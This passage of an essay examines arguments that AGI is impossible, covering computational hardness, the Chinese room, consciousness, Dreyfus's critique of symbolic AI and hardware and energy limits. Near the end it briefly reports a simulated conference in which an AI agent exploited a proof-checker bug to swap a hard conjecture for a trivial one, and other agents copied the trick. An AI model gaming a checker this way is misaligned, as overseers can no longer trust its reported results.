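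Guerzhoy agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved AGI inevitable, and he does not claim that engineers will find the right biases for it. His criticism appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that published the theorem. In a later preprint, van Rooij and Guest still describe AI systems as decoys that "cannot scale".

### Hard in the worst case, easy in most cases

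NP-hardness concerns the worst cases of a problem. SAT is NP-hard, but if each condition has at most two variables, a computer can solve it in polynomial time. Guerzhoy compares the Ingenia Theorem to a claim that one SAT puzzle is intractable because SAT in general is NP-hard. Anyone making that claim would first have to show that the puzzle is one of the hard cases.

The hard cases in Hirahara's proof are particularly unlike human life. When a perfect program exists, it computes a simple rule, which is whether the number of ones at certain positions in x is odd or even. Hirahara notes that Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving simultaneous equations, easily finds a rule that fits the data. The hard part is deciding whether the rule can be compressed below the size limit.

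Writing such a rule down without compression takes about n bits, one for each position. The size limit in the hard cases must therefore be below about n bits, or the question would be trivial. If a situation took a megabyte to describe, the hard cases would concern programs smaller than about a megabyte, whereas large language models are many gigabytes in size. Van Rooij and colleagues allow Dr. Ingenia to buy more memory, and a little more would solve the problem in these cases.

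Nobody has proved that learning without a size limit is NP-hard, and Hirahara describes serious obstacles to such a proof. Learning is intractable in the worst case if standard cryptographic assumptions are true, since a method that could learn every efficiently computable pattern could break codes. So a version of the theorem without the limit is probably true, but its known hard cases look like encrypted messages.

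A problem that is hard in the worst case may still be easy on typical cases. No one has ruled out that P ≠ NP and yet every NP problem is easy on average, a hypothetical world researchers call Heuristica. Hirahara cites a result that learning from efficiently generated examples would be feasible there, at least without a tight size limit. Few computer scientists think we live in Heuristica, because modern cryptography would fail there. Hirahara and Nanashima show in *A Sharp Characterization of Pessiland* that NP is hard on average exactly when it is hard on average to estimate how short a program can describe a pattern in imperfect data. But hardness on average is relative to some distribution of cases, and someone would still have to connect that distribution to human behaviour.

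### Evolution and children

Evolution had no examples of human behaviour to copy, so it produced human minds without solving AI-by-Learning, and the theorem does not directly apply to it. But van Rooij and colleagues go beyond the theorem when they say in their abstract that "creating systems with human(-like or -level) cognition" is intractable. Evolution created such systems. If they mean only systems that learn from human data, their claim does not rule out other routes to AGI.

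Guerzhoy (2026) argues in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* that anyone who thinks both that minds are physical and that no physical process can tractably produce human-level language must accept either that P = NP or that an exponentially unlikely event happened on Earth. He finds P = NP easier to believe. A simpler option is to give up the idea that producing such minds is intractable.

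Evolution's billions of years and countless organisms were not enough for a blind search. Even 10⁴⁰ trials would cover every combination of only about 133 yes-or-no choices, and the human genome has about three billion letters. Evolution must have exploited structure by keeping partial successes and building on them, unless it was extraordinarily lucky. Chalmers's argument from evolution leaves the same possibility of luck open.

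Nearly all children learn to talk and behave like the people around them within a few years, from a limited and messy sample of what those people do, so luck can't explain their success. If cognition is computation, as van Rooij and colleagues assume, then a child's brain is a computational method for learning human-like behaviour in feasible time. This contradicts the claim that human behaviour is too complex for any feasible method to learn. It is consistent with the theorem, because no child could learn every pattern that a short program can produce.

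The best reply is that evolution did the hard part of the learning before children were born, by giving them brains that are unusually good at learning what humans do. Children also get answers when they speak, whereas Dr. Ingenia only collects examples. Engineers may therefore need a comparably good starting point or a different kind of training. The theorem doesn't establish how hard either would be to find.

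## Understanding, bodies and living tissue

Van Rooij and colleagues grant that human thought is a form of computation, but other critics of AI don't. These critics think a living person has something that no program can provide, such as understanding, consciousness or a body. Even if they are right, this counts against AGI defined by ability only if some task requires the missing thing, and several of them don't claim that any task does.

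### The Chinese room

In the 1970s Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned, and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. People who hear the story will say that he didn't eat the hamburger, although nobody told them so. Schank's programs could give such answers too, and some researchers concluded that the programs understood the stories.

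In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) argues that computers programmed to answer questions understand nothing. He imagines himself locked in a room with a pile of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and rules in English that tell him which Chinese symbols to hand out in response to others. He recognises the symbols only by their shapes. Unknown to him, the people outside call the incoming symbols "questions" and the outgoing ones "answers". With practice, his answers become as good as a native speaker's, but he still doesn't know a word of Chinese. Searle concludes that a computer running the same program doesn't understand Chinese either, because it has nothing that he lacks.

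The argument has three premises:

1. A program is a set of rules for handling symbols by their shape, i.e. by their syntax.
2. Thoughts have meaning, or semantics. A thought about hamburgers is about hamburgers.
3. Syntax alone is not enough for meaning.

It follows that running a program is not enough for having thoughts. The Chinese room is meant to support the claim that syntax is not enough for meaning.

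In his Chinese room argument, Searle assumes that a program's answers, seen from outside, are "absolutely indistinguishable from those of native Chinese speakers". The argument therefore can't show that computers will be bad at Chinese, or at anything else. It doesn't show that they will be good at it either, because he only supposes that such a program exists. People who cite the argument as proof that AGI will never match human abilities have misunderstood it.

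Searle holds that machines can think, because brains are machines and they think. He accepts that an artificial brain with neurons sufficiently like ours would also think, and that Martians with a different chemistry might. He denies only that running the right program is enough by itself to produce thought.

The thought experiment also makes the program look much simpler than it would be. A language model with 100 billion parameters needs roughly 200 billion arithmetic operations to produce each word or part of a word. A man who did one operation a second would need over 6,000 years to produce one. Our intuitions about a man with a rulebook may not be a good guide to a process this large, although its size doesn't prove that anything in the room understands Chinese.

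### Three replies and Searle's answers

According to the systems reply, the man is only one component, like the processor in a computer, and the whole system of man, rules and scratch paper understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, and that he still wouldn't understand Chinese even though the entire system would be inside him.

This answer assumes that no part of the man can understand something that he doesn't, which is less obvious than it sounds. Part of a cyclist's brain works out how far to lean in a bend, but the cyclist usually can't explain how. If you ask the man in English what the Chinese story was about, he has no idea, though he will tell you about the hamburger if you ask in Chinese. Searle accuses his critics of simply insisting that the system understands, but he comes close to doing the same when he denies it.

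Searle also worries that the systems reply proves too much. The stomach processes information under some description, so perhaps it understands things as well. Critics could answer that nobody can have a conversation with a stomach. Searle says that outsiders could treat food as information if they wanted to. They could, but the stomach still couldn't answer their questions.

In the robot reply, the computer controls a robot with a camera, arms and legs, so its symbol for "hamburger" is connected to actual hamburgers. Searle again imagines himself in the computer's place. Some of the symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he hands out move the legs, but he doesn't know this and understands no more than before. If he is right, the robot has no understanding, even though it can fetch a hamburger.

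Defenders of the brain simulator reply propose a program that copies the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle replaces the program with a man who opens and closes valves in an enormous set of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. He thinks it's absurd that the man and the pipes together could understand Chinese. In his view, the program copies only the pattern of firings and leaves out whatever property of neurons causes understanding. He doesn't say what that property is, and calls it an empirical question whether other materials could have the same effect.

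Some of Searle's critics combined all three replies by imagining a robot with a simulated brain and fully human behaviour. Searle admits that it would be "rational and indeed irresistible" to credit this robot with a mind, until we learned that a program produced its behaviour. That discovery would change our beliefs about the robot's inner life, but not what it had already done or how well it could do its job.

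### A machine that looks up every answer

The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that makes the question about performance harder to avoid. Its builders store every sensible conversation of a certain length in a table. When someone types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way and prints the next line. It seems as clever as the people who filled in the table, but it only looks up the replies they wrote.

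The machine can even appear to learn. If you invent a card game and explain the rules, the table already contains your explanation, followed by a sensible first move. If we define intelligence only by performance, the machine is as intelligent as a person for as long as the conversation lasts. Most people would say it isn't intelligent at all, and they are probably right about the ordinary meaning of the word. If so, good performance doesn't logically guarantee intelligence.

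Nobody could build the machine, though. If the human types 500 words in total and has ten sensible choices for each, the table needs entries for 10^500 different inputs. The observable universe has about 10^80 atoms, so even at one entry per atom, the atoms would run out after about 80 words. The machine also fails completely once a conversation exceeds the length its builders planned for, whereas a person can keep talking.

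A machine that fits in a building is far too small to store a list of all its answers, so it has to generate them by using regularities in language and in the things people talk about. Its method therefore affects its performance when memory and time are limited. An essay in The New Atlantis compares two ways to sort a bookshelf. One person repeatedly searches the unsorted books for the title that comes first alphabetically. Another picks a book at random, puts earlier titles to its left and later ones to its right, then repeats the process on each side. Both end up with the same shelf, but with 10,000 books the first person makes about 50 million comparisons and the second only about 160,000.

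The essay uses such cases to argue that matching human inputs and outputs does not amount to having a mind. That may be true, but AGI in the sense of ability doesn't require a mind. The lookup machine does illustrate a risk in testing AI, though. If a language model was trained on the exam questions, it might score highly only because it had stored the answers. Testers need new questions to find out whether it can do more than that.

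### Consciousness as a property of life

In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth (2025) separates intelligence from consciousness. Intelligence is about what a system can do. A system is conscious if it feels like something to be that system, as it probably does for a bat and probably doesn't for a stone. Seth defends a form of biological naturalism, the view that only living things are conscious, though perhaps not all of them.

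Much of Seth's argument depends on the difference between brains and computers. Engineers designed computers so that the same software can run on different hardware. Brains did not evolve that way, and Seth sees no clear division between what a brain does and what it is made of. For example, nitric oxide, which neurons use as a signal, passes freely through cell membranes instead of travelling along connections. Some neurons also seem to fire partly to protect themselves from harmful by-products of their own metabolism. Seth therefore doubts that a silicon chip could ever replace a neuron exactly. If it could not, that would undermine the thought experiment about replacing neurons one by one.

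Seth argues in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* (2026) that brains also differ from algorithms in their relation to time. An algorithm stays the same even if a million years pass between two of its steps, but a living thing must constantly work against decay or it dies.

These are good reasons not to assume that a program could be conscious, though Seth doesn't claim that they disprove it. They have much less bearing on ability, because a machine can do what a brain does without working the same way. A robot that needed a million years to catch a ball would miss it, but a faster chip would solve that problem without needing a metabolism.

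It's also unclear whether life is the relevant difference. Seth describes an experiment in which Adrian Thompson used artificial evolution to configure computer chips for various functions. Some of the resulting designs depended on where components lay in relation to the chip's power supply, and others on the temperature of the room. It was hard to separate what these chips did from what they were made of, yet nobody would call them alive. In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, Kleiner supports research on the biological view but points out that most of the properties Seth explores may not be unique to living systems.

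Seth leaves some room for a limit on machine ability, because he suggests that consciousness might be useful, or even necessary, for some forms of intelligence. He thinks the two are probably independent, though, as far as logic and the laws of nature are concerned. He expects AI systems to get smarter, but warns against assuming that they will become conscious as they do. He notes that people readily attribute feelings to chatbots, which can hold a conversation, but that nobody seems to attribute them to AlphaFold, a rather similar system that predicts the structure of proteins.

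### Simulating a mind and having one

Lerchner (2026), in *The Abstraction Fallacy*, tries to show that no computation can produce consciousness, whatever consciousness turns out to be. He works at Google DeepMind, but according to PPC Land's *Google DeepMind researcher argues AI can never be conscious* (2026), he states that his findings do not reflect his employer's views. His argument runs roughly as follows:

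1. A chip contains voltages, not symbols. It carries out a computation only under some mapping f from its physical states to symbols. If the chip goes from state p to state p′ while the program goes from A to A′, the mapping must give f(p) = A and f(p′) = A′.
2. Physics doesn't determine the mapping. The same series of voltages could stand for a melody, the melody played backwards, or a series of share prices.
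3. So somebody has to choose the mapping, and only a conscious being with concepts of its own can do that.
4. So computation depends on consciousness, and can't be what produces it.

Lerchner calls the conscious being a "mapmaker". He distinguishes simulating a process, which means tracking it with symbols, from instantiating it, which means physically carrying it out. A computer can simulate photosynthesis in perfect detail without making any glucose. In the same way, he argues, a computer could simulate a mind without producing any experience.

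The argument is weakest where it moves from choosing a description to producing the thing described. Someone has to decide what to call a chip's states, but the chip goes through them whatever anyone calls them. Its physical organisation also determines what it would have done with a different input, which rules out many of the mappings that would fit a single run. A defender of conscious AI can say that this organisation matters and the labels don't. Lerchner would answer that any consciousness must then come from the chip's physical makeup and not from the program. They would then disagree about whether the right physical organisation is enough for experience, which the melody example doesn't resolve.

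Functionalists think it is enough. They define a mental state by its role, meaning what causes it, what it causes, and how it interacts with other mental states. Computational functionalists add that the right program can supply these roles, which assumes that different materials can perform the same function. They can accept everything Lerchner says about photosynthesis and still deny that minds are like that. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness* argues that a simulated calculator really adds, and that you can really play a game on a simulated Atari console. The next contributor agrees and thinks that consciousness may resemble thinking, which seems computational, but hasn't seen a compelling argument for this. The examples show that some simulations are real instances of what they simulate, but leave open whether simulated pain is real pain.

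Another reply to Lerchner, *Computation Enables Action*, starts from the idea that there is nothing magical about biological brains. Lerchner can accept this, because he allows that engineers might build a conscious system without living cells if it had the right physical properties. He denies only that software could give it those properties.

Most work that people want from AGI produces information, so it is more like addition than photosynthesis. Lerchner does not dispute this. He expects AGI to be a powerful tool without feelings, and he welcomes this because nobody would have to worry about its welfare.

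Lerchner thinks a computer could reproduce human behaviour as closely as anyone likes, so a lack of feelings need not limit what it can do. He holds that experience has physical effects, for example when pain makes someone say "I am in pain", but in a computer, voltages can produce the same words. A functionalist would make the same prediction about behaviour, so no test of ability can decide between the two views.

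### Dreyfus and skills without rules

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus did predict that computers would fail at things. In 1965 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, hired him for the summer and got a paper that compared AI research to alchemy. He developed the criticism in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), where he attacked four assumptions:

- **Biological:** the brain works with something like on/off switches.
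- **Psychological:** the mind handles pieces of information according to formal rules.
- **Epistemological:** all knowledge can take the form of such rules or symbols, even if people don't store it that way.
- **Ontological:** the world consists of independent facts, each of which a symbol could represent.

Dreyfus thought AI could succeed only if at least one of these assumptions was true, and that researchers treated them as certain when they were only hypotheses. The biological assumption was losing support by the early 1970s. The epistemological assumption was more important, because a computer would not need to think like a human if its programmers could write down everything people know.

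He thought they couldn't, because much of what people know is a skill. Later, in *Mind over Machine* (1986), written with his brother Stuart, he distinguished "knowing-that" from "knowing-how". People use knowing-that when they reason through a problem in steps, as a beginner driver does. An experienced driver uses knowing-how, taking in the situation and responding, usually without considering alternatives. People recognise faces and find the right thing to say in the same way. Dreyfus, who drew on the philosophers Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty, held that people's sense of what matters in a situation comes from having a body, goals and a culture.

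Suppose someone in a kitchen asks you to watch the milk. You know they want you to take the pan off the heat when the milk rises, not just observe it boiling over. You also know that you may leave the milk if a child falls down the stairs. A programmer could add a rule for the child, but would then need rules for the doorbell, the smoke alarm, and how serious the fall was. Each rule needs further rules about when to apply it, and people seem to manage without any of them.

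As an objection to programs made of such rules, this is very strong. As an objection to computers in general, it has a gap:

1. Skilled people don't act by following rules.
2. Computers only follow rules.
3. So computers can't have the skills that people have.

The word "rule" means different things in the two premises. The rules that people don't follow are about milk and children, while the rules that a computer must follow can be about multiplying and adding numbers. A neural network that recognises faces contains no rule about noses. It learns from examples, through small changes to millions of numbers, and its programmers usually can't say how it tells two sisters apart. The network follows rules in the sense that every computer does, but it still does something that Dreyfus classed as know-how.

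### His record

Dreyfus was right about the timetable. The AI pioneer Herbert Simon had predicted that by 1967 a computer would be world chess champion and prove an important new theorem, but neither happened in time.

Dreyfus's own record on chess is more mixed. In the mid-1960s he pointed out that no computer could yet play a decent game, and that a ten-year-old had beaten the leading program. Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, then arranged for him to play a newer program called Mac Hack, and Dreyfus lost. He protested, fairly, that he had never said computers would *never* play chess, but his account of skill did encourage that inference. He held that experts see what is important in a position and do not search through combinations of moves. Deep Blue searched through enormous numbers of moves and beat the world champion in 1997. Even if Dreyfus's account of how people play chess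 is right, it may be a poor guide to how well a machine can play.

Dreyfus has a strong claim to have won the argument over symbolic AI, the attempt to build intelligence out of explicit symbols and rules. By the 1980s some researchers were turning to neural networks and to robots that didn't rely on high-level symbols, and neural networks later succeeded at many tasks where written rules had failed. In 2007 Dreyfus said he figured he had won and the other side had given up. But the methods that replaced symbolic AI run on ordinary computers. He was right about what was wrong with the programs of his time, but his criticism didn't show that computers couldn't run better ones.

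### Are computers in the world?

Learning from examples avoids the problem of writing down tacit knowledge, but it does not address Dreyfus's other point, about bodies and culture. The Norwegian philosopher Ragnar Fjelland revived that point in 2020, arguing that AGI is impossible in principle, even with modern machine learning, because computers are not in the world. In his view, people acquire their intelligence by growing up with a body among other people, which computers do not do.

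Computers are physical objects, so the claim that they are not in the world is false if taken literally. It could instead mean that they have no contact with the things their words refer to, that they can't act on those things, or that they don't have a life in which anything matters to them. Each reading leads to a different prediction about their abilities.

Language models are a good test of whether understanding requires contact with the world, because the early ones learned from text alone. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued in 2021 that a machine exposed only to language can't gain the understanding of the world that language requires. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google had suggested that language can make up for missing senses, citing Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing at nineteen months and became a noted author.

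Efimov, Dubrovsky and Matveev (2023), in *What's Stopping Us Achieving Artificial General Intelligence?*, reply that Keller still had touch, which she used constantly. They also recall a Soviet experiment in which four deaf-blind students graduated from Moscow State University. All four had lost their sight and hearing after learning to speak, and each still had some of one or the other, although officials claimed that they had been deaf and blind from birth and that education had formed their minds from nothing. Efimov and colleagues are right that such people are nothing like a program that has only received text, so these examples don't show whether text is enough for a machine.

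Language models provide better evidence. Chatbots now give good answers to most everyday questions about things like kitchens, children and boiling milk, including questions that nobody has asked in quite the same words before. If a machine needed a body to acquire common sense, they should be very bad at this. They still make strange mistakes, and many newer models have also learned from images, so their success no longer shows what a machine can learn from text alone. But it is strong evidence against the view that nobody can get this background knowledge into a computer. People have written a great deal about the world without trying to turn it into rules, and a machine can apparently learn much of what they left implicit.

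A machine that can talk about saving milk may still be unable to save it. Efimov and colleagues divide a machine's possible surroundings into four kinds, depending on whether they are virtual or physical and whether the task involves language. A chatbot works in the virtual, verbal kind. They would use the name AGI only for a robot that can learn and act in all four, and in 2023 they considered real interaction with the physical world extremely difficult for AI. No chatbot could ever qualify under their definition, however clever it became, though one could under definitions that leave out physical tasks.

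Robots bear more directly on the arguments of Dreyfus and Fjelland. In some recent robots, as Lerchner describes, a neural network turns raw sensor data directly into motor commands, and nobody writes rules about the objects the robot handles. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence reported that robots running its model π0.5 had done chores such as putting dishes in a sink, in kitchens and bedrooms that were not in the training data and that nobody had described to them in advance. These were the company's own tests, the chores were simple, and the robots sometimes failed. An eight-year-old child would have been more reliable. The result is good evidence against the claim that a computer can't act sensibly in an unfamiliar place, but weak evidence that robots will reach human skill.

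Even Lerchner, who denies that a robot could feel anything, accepts that sensors and motors can connect its symbols to the things they stand for. He compares the robot to a weather model that receives live data from the atmosphere, and says the model doesn't become the atmosphere. The data does improve the model's forecasts, though, and that improvement matters to the question of what a machine can do.

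Fjelland could answer that a robot with a camera still isn't in the world as a person is, because it has no childhood and nothing is at stake for it. That is true of present robots, but to show a limit on ability, he must also claim that growing up is the only way to acquire what children acquire. Landgrebe and Smith need a similar claim about emulating the brain, and Fjelland's is no easier to defend. A language model gets its knowledge of human culture from what people have written, and a robot can practise a movement thousands of times without caring whether it succeeds. Either method might stop well short of human ability, but the lack of a childhood doesn't prove that it will. Tests of robots and language models can show whether it does.

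## Physical limits of silicon computers

Even the right program needs a computer that people can build, power and cool. Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist who works on making AI models run efficiently, thinks engineers have nearly reached the limits of what such computers can do. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, a blog post from December 2025, he complains that people who write about AGI treat computing as an abstract idea rather than a physical process.

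### Dettmers's argument

The post covers a lot of ground, but its main argument is roughly this:

1. Computation is physical. A computer has to bring data together before it can work on them, and moving data costs time and energy.
2. Smaller transistors have made the work itself very cheap but have helped much less with the movement.
3. Linear progress needs exponential resources, so each further step of the same size costs several times as much as the last.
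4. Better chips used to cover this rising cost, but chips no longer improve much.
5. So the cost of progress now grows exponentially, and within a year or two further scaling will be physically infeasible.
6. So AGI will not happen.

The first two steps are sound. A processor keeps the data it needs soonest in small stores called caches. Its L1, L2 and L3 caches use the same technology, but the larger ones are slower because their contents lie farther from the core. Dettmers says that the resources needed to move data grow with the square of the distance. He thinks a chip that does 10^19 operations a second would be easy to make but useless, because no memory could supply it with data fast enough.

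The speed at which a language model serves one user can be limited by how fast the chip reads memory. Suppose a model has 100 billion parameters of one byte each and runs on a chip that reads 4 terabytes a second from memory and does 10^15 operations a second. To produce one word, the chip must read all 100 gigabytes, which takes 25 milliseconds. The arithmetic takes 0.2 milliseconds, so the arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time. If 100 people use the model at once, the chip can read each parameter once and apply it to all of them, producing 100 words in about the same time. Dettmers points out that large models are therefore cheap to run only for companies with many users.

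He gives two reasons for the third step: resources take up space and get in each other's way, and new ideas in a mature field mostly refine old ones. His example is particle physics, where increasingly expensive experiments have produced few answers. The general tendency is plausible, but we can't use it to predict how expensive the next step in AI will be.

To support the fourth step, Dettmers says that graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that train most AI models, reached their best performance for the money around 2018. Since then, he says, manufacturers have added features that could each improve performance only once, such as special circuits for multiplying matrices, faster memory, and numbers of 16, then 8, then 4 bits. Shorter numbers are quicker to move and multiply, but 4 bits can be halved only twice more. Dettmers is probably right that few gains of this kind remain. But a long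 trend can consist entirely of one-off improvements, as long as engineers keep finding new ones.

The post's argument fails at the last step because it gives no estimate of how much computing AGI needs. Slower progress rules out AGI only if AGI needs more computing than the remaining progress can provide.

Dettmers uses a demanding definition of AGI that includes physical work. He expects robots to have little impact, since training data from the physical world are expensive and factories already have specialised machines. He says many of the remaining jobs aren't worth automating, such as stitching sleeves to a T-shirt or unloading his dishwasher, which takes him two minutes. These objections are mostly about whether anyone would buy a general robot rather than whether anyone could build one. He also leaves out plumbers and nurses, who do physical work outside factories that people pay a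 lot for. This part of his argument doesn't apply to definitions of AGI that cover only non-physical work.

He also compares computers with brains. He says humans have reached a physical limit on intelligence because a pregnant woman with a larger brain could not digest enough food for herself and the child. Even if this is true of humans, it is a poor guide to the limits of data centres, because their owners can connect them to more power stations.

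### Unused capacity

Dan Fu, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, replied within days in a post called *Yes, AGI Can Happen*. He also works for Together AI, a company that runs models for customers. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), he argues that developers use far less than the full capacity of the hardware they already have. Large training runs often achieve only about 20% of the arithmetic their chips could theoretically do, and finished models often achieve less than 10% when answering users.

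If training could reach 100% utilisation, the same chips would do five times as much. Answering users, at 5% utilisation, could in principle become 20 times more efficient. Nobody will reach 100%, partly because chips have to wait for memory, as Dettmers describes, so the low figures support both men to some extent. The unused capacity Fu points to is finite, like the features on Dettmers's list, but it shows that better software can deliver more computing even if chips stop improving. Dylan Patel, founder of the chip analysis firm SemiAnalysis, makes a bolder claim in Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*. He says that designing models, software and chips together can turn a series of twofold gains into a hundredfold one, which would take almost seven doublings.

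Fu also argues that models lag behind advances in hardware. The models in use in late 2025 had been trained on older chips, and the results of training on clusters of more than 100,000 of the newest chips were not yet known.

The two men disagree less about what AI is good for. When they debated in January 2026 on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?*, both recommended using AI agents for real work. However, Dettmers reports spending over 100 hours on an agent for his email before he timed it with a stopwatch and found that plain Gmail was faster.

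### One or two more years of scaling?

Dettmers wrote in December 2025 that there was "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling left". The first of those years ends in December 2026, so his forecast can still come true, but construction has shown no sign of stopping. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI data centres through satellite images and permits, reports that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024 (a factor of about 3.3 a year).

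The leading AI data centers in mid-2024 had the computing power of about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI projected that Colossus 2, a data center in Tennessee built by Elon Musk's xAI, would have the equivalent of 1.4 million in 2026.

Dettmers predicted that once chips stopped improving, developers would need many more of them to make progress, so the construction of more data centers doesn't refute him. It does make it unlikely that scaling will become physically infeasible by the end of 2026. He also suggested that Google's Gemini might mark a plateau in what models can do, but test scores have kept rising since. Whether construction will continue at this rate through 2027 is harder to predict and depends mostly on finances.

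Colossus 2 draws about 946 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), while the city of San Diego averages about 800. A human brain runs on roughly 20 watts, so the site uses as much power as 47 million brains. But brains need bodies, and a resting person uses about 100 watts in total, so the site uses as much power as 9.5 million people. We can't infer from these figures how much power a single human-level machine would need, because a site like this can train large models and serve millions of users.

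### How much computing does a brain do?

Computation is usually measured in floating point operations, or FLOPs. Each FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2020) used four methods to estimate how many FLOPs per second a computer would need to match the brain. He consulted more than 30 experts.

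One method estimates the computing power needed to match the brain by counting the signals that cross its synapses. The brain has about 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and neurons fire perhaps once a second or less on average, so about 10^13 to 10^15 signals cross synapses every second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 floating-point operations (FLOP) to reproduce the effect of each signal, including learning, the total is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP a second. Carlsmith doubts that the brain's other chemical signals would add much. He thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP a second is enough to match the brain at its tasks.

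In 2015, Dettmers published a far higher figure, at least 10^21, and concluded that a technological singularity was unlikely this century. His calculation multiplies the number of synapses by the number of branches on a neuron, and then by several recent moments. That seems excessive, because each branch holds only some of a neuron's synapses, and a program can update a running total instead of recomputing the past. Adding where he multiplies, and skipping silent synapses, would lower the result by a factor of roughly 50,000 and put it within Carlsmith's range. Dettmers thought 10^21 was itself too low because it left out processes such as changes in gene activity, but nobody knows how much those matter to thought.

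A machine may also need less computation than the brain uses, because engineers could find more efficient methods than evolution did. For this reason, *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* treats the brain's computation as an upper bound. This bound still assumes that somebody can write the program.

### The minimum cost of erasing a bit

Physics sets a floor on the energy these operations take. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing information always produces heat. A bit that might be 0 or 1 has two possible states, and resetting it to 0 leaves only one. The disorder that disappears from the memory has to reappear in the surroundings, as heat of at least

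E = kT ln 2

for each bit, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At a room temperature of 300 kelvin, this is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693, or about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Twenty watts would therefore pay for about 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second.

An ordinary multiplication of two 8-bit numbers keeps one 8-bit result and loses about 8 bits, plus a few more in intermediate steps. On this basis, Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough research note, assumes 10 erasures per operation and estimates a limit of about 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule. The best chips reach about 10^13 FLOP per joule, and only with low-precision numbers. The table shows the power needed for the arithmetic alone under different estimates of the brain's computation.

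| FLOP a second | Whose estimate | Power with today's best chips | Power at Landauer's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | Carlsmith, low end of the count | 1 watt | 0.3 microwatts |
| 10^15 | Carlsmith, more likely than not enough | 100 watts | 33 microwatts |
| 10^17 | Carlsmith, high end of the count | 10 kilowatts | 3 milliwatts |
| 10^21 | Dettmers (2015) | 100 megawatts | 33 watts |

The brain is only five times as efficient as the best chips if the estimate of 10^15 is right, and 500 times as efficient if 10^17 is right. The last row also gives a reason to doubt the highest estimate. A brain that performed 10^21 ordinary 8-bit operations a second would need at least 33 watts, and the brain has only about 20. Dettmers could reply that a computer may need many operations to imitate something a neuron does in one, so the limit on the brain's own operations doesn't limit how many a computer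 would need to simulate it.

Chips won't reach Landauer's limit soon, if ever. Forethought cites an Epoch AI estimate that present technology could become about 200 times more energy efficient. If efficiency improves by a factor of 1.5 each year, chips would achieve that gain in 13 years. At the same rate, reaching Landauer's limit would take about 37 years and require an entirely different technology.

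Landauer's limit applies only to steps that lose information. An AND gate, for example, takes two bits and returns one, and if the result is 0, the input could have been any of three pairs of bits. A reversible computer would keep enough information at every step to run backwards, so in principle it could use less energy than the limit, but nobody has built one that competes with ordinary chips.

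### How fast effective compute grows

Dettmers's third step says that progress needs exponential resources, and for the past decade AI has had them. Genewein and colleagues multiply three rates of growth:

- Better hardware gives about 1.5 times as much computing for the same money each year.
- Spending on hardware grows by a factor of about 2.5 a year.
- Better algorithms make the same computing go about 3 times as far each year.

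Multiplied together, these gains come to 11.25 times a year, which Genewein and colleagues round down to 10. They call the product effective compute, because cutting the operations a program needs to a third has the same effect as tripling the number of chips. The total is very uncertain. One estimate they cite puts the gain from algorithms at 6 times a year, which would double the total.

Suppose that each equal step of progress takes ten times as much effective compute as the one before. The time between steps then depends on which of the three trends continue:

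| What keeps improving | Growth per year | Time for a tenfold increase | Increase in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware, spending and algorithms | 11.25 | 11 months | 30 billion |
| Hardware and algorithms | 4.5 | 18 months | 3.4 million |
| Algorithms only | 3 | 25 months | 59,000 |
| Hardware only | 1.5 | 5.7 years | 58 |

Growth in spending is the trend most certain to end. Even starting from $100 billion a year, spending that grew 2.5-fold annually would reach about $950 trillion a year after ten years, several times the output of the world economy. If Dettmers is right about chips, hardware would stop contributing as well. If algorithms alone kept improving at the same rate, each step would take about two years instead of one. Dettmers might answer that the rate won't last, since he considers the transformer, the design behind current language models, close to physically optimal,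 though he gives no calculation for this. But researchers need computing power to test new algorithms, so a halt in the other two trends would probably slow algorithmic progress too.

Genewein and colleagues list seven bottlenecks between AGI and ASI, several of which could also slow progress towards AGI. Only one directly concerns the supply of money, chips, energy and land. They agree with Dettmers that moving data between chips could become the main limit as models grow, unless engineers develop new kinds of hardware. AI has some room to use more electricity, since Forethought estimated in early 2025 that AI chips used only 0.1 to 0.3% of the world's supply.

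Training data could run out, because models are growing faster than the amount of new human text. Models that train repeatedly on their own unfiltered output can get worse, though simulations and carefully selected model output may make up for the shortage. The present method, based on large pretrained neural networks, may also be insufficient. More chips would then help only until researchers needed a new idea.

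New ideas are also getting harder to find. Keeping up Moore's law takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Genewein and colleagues reply that if artificial researchers existed, a little over a year of growth in effective compute would be enough to run 18 times as many of them. These artificial researchers would still have to wait for their experiments to finish.

That wait matters most if the report's "abstraction barrier" is real. This is Lerchner's hypothesis that systems trained on human concepts can't form new ones. A model that had read only texts from before Newton, for example, would probably not have arrived at general relativity. To get past this barrier, a machine might have to learn from the physical world, where it would need to wait for chemical reactions to finish.

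Progress is also hard to measure, because nobody knows how to test general ability beyond the human level, and automatic tests encourage cheating. In one simulated mathematics conference, an AI agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a hard conjecture with a trivial one. Other agents copied the trick, although some protested. The last of the seven bottlenecks is a deliberate slowdown by governments or companies, perhaps after an accident. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether any of them would stop progress or only delay it.

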